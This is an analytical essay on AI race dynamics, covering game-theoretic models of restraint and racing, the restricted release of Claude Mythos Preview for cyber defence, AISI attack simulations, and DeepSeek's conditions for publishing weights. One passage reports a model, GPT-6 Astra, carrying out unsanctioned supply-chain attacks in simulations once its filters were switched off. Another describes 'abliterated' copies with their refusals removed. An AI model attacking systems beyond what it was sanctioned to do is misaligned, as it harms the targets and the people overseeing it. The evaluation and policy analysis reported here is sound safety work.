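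| It holds back while the other races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better against a rival that holds back (4 rather than 3) and also against a rival that races (2 rather than 1). Both sides therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Trust doesn't change this, because racing is worth exactly 1 more however likely the rival is to hold back. If one side thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*.

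In the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, each side likes joint restraint best. If a side trusts the other to hold back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is therefore better when *p* exceeds one half. Joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, because each side does best by matching what it expects the other to do.

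The two developers in the opening example are in an assurance game, except that racing alone and racing together are worth the same to each. They would be in a prisoner's dilemma if each bore only 5 per cent of the harm, and earned 10 if it released alone but 4 if both released. Releasing alone would then be worth 5, joint restraint 0, joint release −1 and restraint alone −5. The share of the harm a developer bears can therefore determine which game it is in, and courts and legislators can change that share.

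Solving the prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs. A penalty of 1.5 for racing would reduce the payoffs from racing from 4 and 2 to 2.5 and 0.5, making it better to hold back whatever the rival does. Even a sincere promise from the rival achieves nothing. In the assurance game, credible information can be enough. A side with trust of 0.4 races, since holding back is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4. If inspections raise its trust to 0.6, it holds back, since the values are now 2.8 and 2.6. A penalty also helps in this game, and one of only 0.5 lowers the trust needed from a half to a quarter. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that every change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not the reverse.

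Credible information becomes harder to supply as the number of rivals grows. If one racer is enough to spoil joint restraint, a developer must trust every rival to hold back. If ten rivals each hold back with an independent probability of 90 per cent, the chance that all of them do is only 35 per cent. For that chance to exceed one half, the developer would need to be more than 93 per cent confident in each rival.

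Repeated play can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game. Suppose each side holds back until the other races, and then races forever. A side that races first gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. It gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round, so it has no incentive to race first if each round matters to it at least half as much as the one before. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) says this kind of result requires patient players, endless repetition and actions that everyone can observe, and argues that AI development does not meet these conditions. Observation looks like the hardest condition to meet, since developers can use a model internally for months before outsiders learn of it.

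### Which game the AI race resembles

People who defend racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, argues that whether this is right depends on how likely and how bad a disaster would be. In the post's model, two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If the winner's system is safe, the winner gains *W* and the loser loses *W*. If it is unsafe, there is a disaster and each side loses *D*.

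If one side builds, the other does better to build too, because the danger is then present anyway and winning is better than losing. If the other side holds off, building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, where *q* is the probability of disaster, *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from disaster. Nobody building is worth zero, so building alone is worse than mutual restraint once *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). Below that threshold the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better to build whatever the other does, while above it the race is an assurance game, in which each does better to build only if the other builds. The threshold is a 10 per cent risk if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

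The post concludes that an agreement is then feasible in the game-theoretic sense, and that verification and assurance are the hard part. Under its payoffs, holding off at the switching point is worthwhile only for a side that is completely certain the other will hold off too. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side must still be 63 per cent confident in the other at a 15 per cent risk, and the confidence needed falls below one half only as the risk approaches 20 per cent. An agreement can therefore be possible in principle over a wide range of risks where few governments would trust each other enough to make it.

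The two sides must also roughly agree on how large the risk is. If one puts it at 2 per cent and the other at 20, the first still prefers to race alone, and the second has good reason not to trust it. Some leaders may also value victory more than the post supposes. A commenter pointed out that, for an individual leader, building superintelligence quickly could make the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. If winning is as good as disaster is bad, a leader stops preferring to race only when the risk reaches 50 per cent.

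Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence presents a "trust dilemma", and that the usual reasons for an American race also count against it. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that cares about survival has reason to start a war before the technology is built. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived downsides of AGI exceed the advantage of being first, though the countries may still race. In the model, both countries have the same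 information and the same view of the risks, which leaves out one of the main obstacles to trust.

### How a race reduces safety

So far each side has had only two choices, but developers can also stay in the race and take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the project succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise ends in disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value of a rival's success depends on enmity, which runs from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's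 success as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team gains by changing its choice alone. Suppose enmity is 1, *μ* is 2 and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point, however many rivals it has. The cut also makes disaster one point more likely if that team wins. With two teams, each wins half the time, so the expected loss is also half a point and neither gains by cutting safety. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so the expected loss falls to a fifth of a point and cutting safety becomes attractive. Winning becomes less valuable as safety falls, so the teams stop at a safety level of 0.4. Going from two teams to five therefore raises the risk of disaster from zero to 60 per cent, although no team has become more hostile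 or less competent.

If enmity falls so that each of the five teams regards a rival's success as half as good as its own, the risk drops from 60 to 20 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects and shared discoveries to reduce enmity, and mergers to reduce the number of teams.

Their most surprising result is that information can make the race more dangerous. With enmity at 1 and *μ* at 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

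| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, the leading team knows exactly how much safety it has to give up to win. Suppose it is ahead by 0.2. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing anything below 0.3, and would rather do that than lose. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. The second team could beat that only by abandoning safety altogether, which would make disaster certain, so the leader wins. A team with a large lead can be careful, but close races are common enough that the average risk is higher than when no team knows its position in the race.

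However, extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With enmity at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field. Public knowledge of teams' capabilities can also be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little.

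This result does not contradict the assurance game, where a side needs to know whether its rival is holding back, because the teams here learn something different: how close their rivals are to finishing. An inspection could easily reveal both. As Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, though, secrecy about progress can make agreements harder to reach.

The disasters in the model are accidents, but the model also applies to misuse wherever safeguards take time to build and test. Teams in the model cannot decide not to build, which is the choice that matters most for restraint. The model also assumes that each team considers a disaster equally bad no matter who causes it.

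### Why fear of disaster can speed up a race

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a large danger may not stop a race, because a danger that threatens both sides equally gives neither a reason to let the other go first. In this model, two players compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and takes the whole value *V* if the system is safe. If the system is unsafe, both players lose *D*.

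Suppose going first costs 10, a shared disaster would cost each player 100, and each player's system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. The player that goes first can expect 0.8*V* − 20 − 10, where *V* is what a safe system is worth to it. The player that comes second can expect −20, since it gains nothing from a success and suffers equally from a failure. The expected loss of 20 is the same for both and cancels out, so going first is better whenever 0.8*V* exceeds 10. Each player therefore races once the system is worth more than 12.5, and this threshold would be the same if the disaster were ten times as large.

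Without a rival, the player would compare deployment with doing nothing, take the expected disaster into account, and wait until the system was worth at least 37.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region", where players deploy a system even though they expect to lose by it. In this basic version, a larger disaster widens the region by turning more of the deployments that would happen anyway into expected losses. It does not cause more deployments.

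A planner who cared about both players would be even more cautious and wait for a value of 62.5, because the planner counts the disaster once for each player. So a developer that fully accounts for its own losses still deploys too early, because it ignores what the other player stands to lose. A planner who also counted everyone outside the race would wait longer.

The result changes again when a player trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Take the LessWrong commenter's figures, an 80 per cent chance of things going well in a developer's own hands and 60 per cent in a rival's. By going first, such a player believes it reduces the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points. The worse the disaster would be, the more this reduction is worth. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium", equal to *D* times the difference between the two probabilities. With the cost still at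 10, the model gives these minimum values for deployment:

| Cost of disaster to each player | Race with an equally safe rival | Race with a rival trusted less | No rival | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 18.75 | 25 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 0 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | Below 0 | 37.5 | 62.5 |

When the harm from a disaster is 50, a player that distrusts its rival would deploy a system with no value to keep the rival from going first. At 100, it would accept a loss to do so. The planner's threshold for deploying rises as the harm grows, so the players who fear disaster most depart furthest from what the planner would choose. If both players distrust each other in this way, both race.

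Tan says this result formalises the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism is different. The curse comes from independent errors of judgement and would occur even among people who trusted one another completely. In Tan's model, a player acts because of what it expects its rival to do, and would do so even if it judged every risk correctly and its rival really was less safe. Pooling estimates can nearly remove the curse. If Tan's two players pooled their estimates and agreed that both systems were equally safe, the saviour premium would disappear, but with a disaster cost of 100 they would still race at 12.5, whereas the planner would wait for 62.5.

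Tan proposes changing the payoffs instead. One method is to make a developer deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. In this example, the deposit would have to be 200, twice each player's loss from the disaster, for the players to choose as the planner would. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit such a sum against a global catastrophe, though a smaller deposit would still raise the racing threshold. The other method is to share the prize. If the second player received 40 per cent of the value of a safe system, the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 62.5, the same as the planner's.

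The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that a player compares going first only with coming second, and never with an outcome in which both wait. This is equivalent to raising the rival's probability of release in the opening calculation from 0.8 to 1, so that a developer's own release adds no harm. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, and contrasts this with the model of Abraham and colleagues, in which countries can still choose to cooperate. The two analyses therefore differ less about incentives than about whether a rival might still hold back. If a rival might hold back, the size of the disaster matters again, and a greater danger can make restraint more attractive.

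### The case that cooperation is attainable

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, think developers can often reach this point. Using the same payoffs as the two games, they name five factors that can make holding back worthwhile: more trust that others will cooperate, a larger gain from joint restraint, a smaller loss for a developer that holds back alone, a smaller gain for one that races alone, and a worse outcome if everyone races.

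The assurance game shows how these factors work together. Suppose each developer's payoff is 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 1 if it holds back alone. Each then needs to believe that the other is at least 50% likely to hold back before doing so itself. This threshold would fall to one third if insurance or shared technology raised the payoff for holding back alone to 1.5, or if the payoff when both race fell to 1.5. Trust can then build on itself, because each developer knows that the other needs less persuading. Askell and colleagues warn that distrust can build in the same way, and that hostile talk about rivals can become self-fulfilling.

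"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" recommends correcting false beliefs about how far interests conflict, working together on research, opening development to oversight, and rewarding high safety standards. It also notes that developers can agree on a minimum level of safety and still compete on everything else. This limits what each developer has to give up and makes the agreement easier to defend under competition law than an agreement to stop competing.

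Drug companies, like AI developers, gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of failures. The American nuclear industry inspects itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has a better reputation than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry. This may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear programme and impose meaningful penalties. If so, the example is better evidence for state-backed cooperation than for voluntary promises.

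The paper acknowledges that its model leaves out partial cooperation, companies that neglect safety without intending to, and cases where others cannot tell whether a company has kept an agreement. The last problem is serious because the whole approach relies on one developer having good reason to believe another.

### Whether the winner takes everything

Models of development races usually assume that the first to finish gets most or all of the prize. Askell and colleagues doubt that this is safe to assume. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies find that this often outweighs the advantage of being first. AI development may also have no finish line, in which case developers would keep competing for the lead indefinitely, and losing one round would not exclude them from the next.

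In Tan's model, players have much less reason to race if the second player keeps even a modest share of the value. If it keeps a quarter, the racing threshold doubles from 12.5 to 25. If it keeps half, neither player has any reason to go first. The market for AI models in 2026 looks more like these cases than like a winner-take-all contest. The leading US companies remain close together, and those that fall behind still sell their models. A developer that delays a release for testing usually loses some sales but can recover them later.

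Developers in a race with no finish line are still under pressure to compromise on safety, especially when the gap between them is small. But they have repeated chances to reward restraint and punish those who abandon it, which they would not have if a single system decided the race. Askell and colleagues observe that very rapid progress could remove this advantage by making development more like a game played only once.

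Actors' beliefs also matter, whether or not they are right. A government that thinks the first AGI will give its owner lasting military dominance will act as though second place were worth nothing, and evidence from the market for chatbots or coding tools may not change its mind. Such a government would need very strong proof that its rival is holding back before holding back itself, while a company deciding when to publish a model may need less.

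Even successful cooperation among developers may not protect everyone else. In the opening example, the two developers together bear 40 of the 100 in harm, and people outside the industry bear the other 60. If each developer's profit were 25, both would gain from releasing together, and neither would have any reason to seek an agreement. Better information and greater trust between the developers would therefore not help people outside the industry.

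## Claude Mythos Preview: a model held back, then matched

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. It was a general-purpose language model, but its skill with code made it unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the programs that use those flaws to attack a system. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

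Anthropic gave hosted access to 11 outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

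Anthropic gave defenders access first because it expected other developers, including some less committed to safety, to reach the same capability soon. In a May update under the same title, Anthropic (2026) added that no company, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. The plan's success depends on how much defenders repaired before attackers had a comparable model.

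### The simulated network attack

AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a company network called The Last Ones. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the aim is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The model has to map the network, steal login details, move between machines and take programs apart to see how they work. The steps fall into nine milestones, and each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes.

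AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of Mythos Preview that AISI received after the first evaluation, finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before.

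Ten attempts are too few for a firm ranking. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six successes with a rate of about 26 to 88 per cent.

The simulation is easier than a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, the usual security tools are missing, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but AISI could not say how it would do against well-defended ones. However, results were still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker with a larger budget might get further.

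### How quickly others caught up

GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and completed AISI's attack as often as Mythos Preview's first checkpoint did. Sceptics took such results as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated its model's capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traced part of the dispute to confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. Some tests used an early internal version, which performed close to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. Several older tests were also too easy to show a difference between the models.

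Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure exploit writing. On this combined measure, the April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the previous trend (90 per cent interval, 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. According to Mosk (2026), *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, while Z.ai later reported 54.4 for GLM-5.3. Whether rivals took weeks or months to match Mythos Preview therefore depends on whether they are judged on the network simulation or on exploit writing.

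A model can also have capabilities that customers with hosted access cannot use. OpenAI restricted high-risk cyber work in the public version of GPT-5.5 and offered a less restricted version only to vetted security professionals. In late May, TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* reported that Anthropic intended to release Mythos "in the coming weeks". On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. The same month, it launched another model, Fable 5, with safeguards. Two days after the Mythos 5 release, Epoch AI was still discussing what would happen "if" such capabilities became widely available.

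OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it began rolling out on 3 September. It limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, and the public version refused advanced cyber requests. On 28 September AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks reach their targets through software the targets rely on. According to The Next Web, AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters and saw these attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Although the attacks were not misuse, they indicate what the filters were blocking.

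By October, Anthropic offered security professionals three tiers of access, which included the newer Mythos 5.1 with fewer blocks. Both companies still vetted users of their strongest cyber functions. Anyone who wanted comparable exploit-writing without such checks could use GLM-5.3, whose weights appeared on 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement.

### How long a head start should last

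*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) treats the release decision as a game. A developer with a new model chooses how many weeks defenders may use it before everyone else. Zero weeks is a public release, and an embargo keeps the model from both defenders and attackers. The two sides then race over each flaw.

An attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit. A defender has to find it, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. Each attempt takes a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on the model in use. Shipping always succeeds. With Mythos Preview, for example, finding a flaw has a probability of 0.31 per week, so it takes 1/0.31, or 3.2 weeks, on average. Adding up the steps gives these average times for a single flaw:

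| Release | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo: both sides use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Public release: both use Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders first: only the defender uses Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

A public release speeds up both sides, but it lengthens the attacker's lead from 1.5 to 3.1 weeks because the new model improves exploit writing more than patching. Giving the model to defenders first puts them 1.5 weeks ahead. The full game also lets the attacker work backwards from a shipped patch, as GLM-5.3 later did with Firefox.

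With two flaws, the best head start for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. Compared with a public release, it lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and improves the defender's result by 3.48 units, where one unit is the damage from a week of attacks on an unpatched flaw. Holding the model back costs the developer 0.05 units a week, or 1.2 in all. Landolt and colleagues had to assume this cost because no public data exist, and a higher cost would shorten the best head start.

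The weekly probabilities are also uncertain. Landolt and colleagues got them by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts, who read test results and estimated how often each step would succeed. To test the effect of disagreement among these simulated experts, they drew 150 sets of probabilities from the range of answers and solved the game for one flaw. The defenders-first option was best in 95 per cent of the draws. The median head start was only 12 weeks, and most results fell between 9 and 15. The 95 per cent figure accounts only for disagreement within the panel, and five copies of one model may well share the same mistakes.

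More importantly, the attacker in this game can use only Opus 4.6 until the developer chooses otherwise. Landolt and colleagues leave rival developers to future work, so no substitute model can shorten the head start. GLM-5.3's weights came out about 20 weeks after the April announcement, so they would have ended a 24-week head start almost a month early but would not have affected a 12-week one.

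The game also treats all defenders as one player, who gets the new model. In reality, Anthropic gave it to some defenders and not others, and many of the flaws were in the code of volunteers who had to deal with reports from someone else's model.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Anthropic did not say how many of them the partners had fixed. The clearest count for a single product comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

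Mosk measured the effect across firms using public records of disclosed flaws. The study compares 13 large US organisations that had access with a group of mainly Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The 13 include Anthropic and IBM, which joined in May. Disclosures by the organisations with access more than doubled relative to those by the Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 per organisation per month, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. This is good evidence that they repaired many more flaws, although it doesn't show whether users installed the patches. Chinese firms also work under different disclosure rules.

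The share of these organisations' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 per cent. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share fell because more flaws were disclosed. For example, if attackers exploit 14 flaws and disclosures rise from 1,000 to 2,500, the share drops by 60 per cent even if no attacks were prevented. Mosk's result does answer one worry about the project, that publishing so many flaws would give attackers new targets. It is weaker evidence that the repairs prevented attacks.

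Repairs were much slower in open-source software, where Anthropic ran its own search. A post on the security site Openwall (2026) quotes the first figures from Anthropic's public dashboard, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November:

| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
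| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The maintainers of these projects patched about three flaws a day between the two dates, while Anthropic reported about 21 a day. At that rate of patching, the existing backlog would take nearly four years to clear. Some of the reports are probably false alarms, so the true backlog is smaller.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) responded to Anthropic's May update by complaining that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that the company was asking people to trust figures they could not check. Anthropic had given three reasons there for the low number of patches: many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before publication, some patches appear without any announcement, and maintainers were overloaded. The 90-day period no longer explains much. Even if all 629 patches fixed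 flaws reported by 22 May, 61 per cent of those early reports still had no known patch more than five months later.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an even lower count from outside Anthropic. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Only 15 of those had been added since September, while the ledger had grown by 4,613 entries. Nobody has publicly reconciled Garrity's 217 with Anthropic's 629. Both figures are small compared with the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found by November, most of which no human had reviewed.

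The quality of the reports has also become a problem. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check, some at the maintainers' request. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity. Anthropic loses little from a false alarm, but a volunteer may spend hours on it, so the defensive programme created an externality of its own. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down in May.

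### Who got the head start

The 11 outside launch partners are all based in the United States. IBM joined on 19 May, and on 2 June Anthropic extended access to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries without naming them. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, banks and hospitals that use Windows or iPhones benefit, so a small group of partners can protect a very large number of people. It is therefore sensible to begin with the makers of widely used software, but this does little for people who rely on software from firms outside the programme.

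Independent researchers, who earn a bounty for each valid flaw they find in companies' software, had no access either. Mosk found that those who had worked only on the selected organisations' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch. They reported about two and a half times as many in other companies' code and were just as likely to remain active. Some of the benefit spread to firms without access because the researchers moved to them. Mosk still concludes that the restricted release made software security more unequal between countries.

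The selected firms may not have needed Mythos Preview to find so many flaws. Epoch AI notes that the jump in disclosures could partly reflect the money that came with the project, since earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI tools, and Mythos Preview's first results for them were one minor flaw and four false alarms. Companies also used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They managed this mostly because they were fixing their own code. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in this work were that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Those advantages still matter when human review is the bottleneck.

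The head start seems to have helped large firms with security staff most, and even a few months were valuable to them. Open-source projects had the same months but too few people to use them. Holding the model back for longer would have helped them only if someone had paid for more reviewers and programmers. The $4 million in donations was small compared with the $100 million in credits for finding flaws.

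IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reported that some critics called it a marketing strategy to claim that the model was too dangerous to release. The test results make it hard to dismiss the danger as invented, but Anthropic had both commercial and protective reasons to limit access. After the free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all launch partners, would offer the model through their cloud services. Anthropic suggested in April that such projects might eventually be better run by an independent body, but in the meantime the company decided which defenders got access first.

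## DeepSeek and the release of model weights

Anthropic could widen or end access to Claude Mythos Preview because customers used it as a hosted service. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up this control. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, has published the weights of almost all its large models, according to Clubic's *Craintes sur l'IA*. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek set out conditions under which it would withhold the weights of its most capable models.

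### What a developer gives up

Publishing weights is the clearest unilateral act open to an AI developer, because it needs nobody's consent, nobody can undo it, and one publisher is enough. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, from December 2025, gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. People discovered only after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The official download eventually disappeared, but copies still circulate widely.

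Users can also remove a published model's safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes "abliterated" models, copies that third parties have altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, explained there that the alteration does not make a model more capable. Many of these copies are on Hugging Face, so once one skilled user has removed a model's safeguards, people who do not know how to remove them can use the altered copy.

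People can add safeguards in the same way. In September 2025 Huawei and Zhejiang University published DeepSeek-R1-Safe, an altered version of DeepSeek's R1 model. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Rules* (Jackson, 2025) reported that the altered model scored within 1 per cent of the original on several tests of ability, and that DeepSeek did not appear to have taken part. The model was designed to be safe by the Chinese government's standards, so it also avoids politically sensitive content. But such safeguards do little against deliberate misuse, because someone planning harm can download the original.

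### Why developers publish

Releasing a model's weights attracts users. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify a model and use it commercially. According to Inc. Russia, businesses could then run R1 on their own machines, and cloud companies could sell access to it without involving DeepSeek. This availability became one of DeepSeek's main advantages over OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek could lose customers if it kept its best models closed, because those who must keep their data in-house could turn to open models from Alibaba or from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer.

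A company that is behind also has less to lose by giving its model away, since customers who want the best model will pay a competitor. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports that Chinese developers saw their open releases as research tools and a way to catch up with American rivals.

Some of the models they were catching up with were also open. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and copies leaked online within about a week. That July, it released Llama 2 for commercial use. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese laboratories built on Llama at first, before they became more eager to be independent of US models. Meta replaced Llama with a new family, Muse, in April 2026. According to the Hindustan Times, Meta released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer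 in August, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, urged the United States to lower barriers to open models.

Independence from foreign suppliers matters to both developers and their customers. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer or a foreign government later decides. In *奇安信集团董事长齐向东接受《环球时报》采访*, 白 and 赵 interviewed Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the Chinese security company Qi An Xin, soon after R1 appeared. He said that DeepSeek had broken a near-monopoly held by the United States and a few other countries, and he contrasted its openness with years of technology blockades and commercial barriers.

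Some developers also believe in openness for its own sake. In a description of its training methods, DeepSeek committed to publishing its weights, along with technical reports for researchers and the public. Because openness is also good for business, outsiders cannot tell how much of this commitment comes from conviction. They would learn more from what DeepSeek does with a model that is both popular and dangerous.

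### DeepSeek's conditions

DeepSeek's December 2026 policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek rates a model separately in each area, so a model with a modest overall ranking can still face the strictest rules because of its cyber capabilities. The policy has three levels, and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* sets out what each requires.

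| Level | Capability in a given risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and explicit approval. DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis that documents a sufficient safety margin. Otherwise DeepSeek does not publish |

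A red line marks a risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The policy takes its red lines from a framework by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies an earlier version of this framework. It examines where a model is used, where the threat comes from, and which of the model's capabilities would make the harm possible. The same model may therefore cross a red line if criminals can run it privately, but not if they can use it only through a service that monitors them.

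For this reason, when DeepSeek tests any model it may publish, it leaves out the filters that protect its own website, since those filters don't come with the weights. It also tests both what a model can do and what it tends to do. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports DeepSeek's reasoning that a model able to deceive people but not inclined to differs from one that does. This distinction matters for loss of control, but a model's good inclinations are less reassuring about misuse, because a user with the weights can change them.

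凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports that DeepSeek can postpone a model's release, publish another version or remove the dangerous capability if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It can also keep the model on its own servers. According to a sentence from the policy quoted in Exame, the question is usually through which channel and on what terms to release a model, rather than whether to release it.

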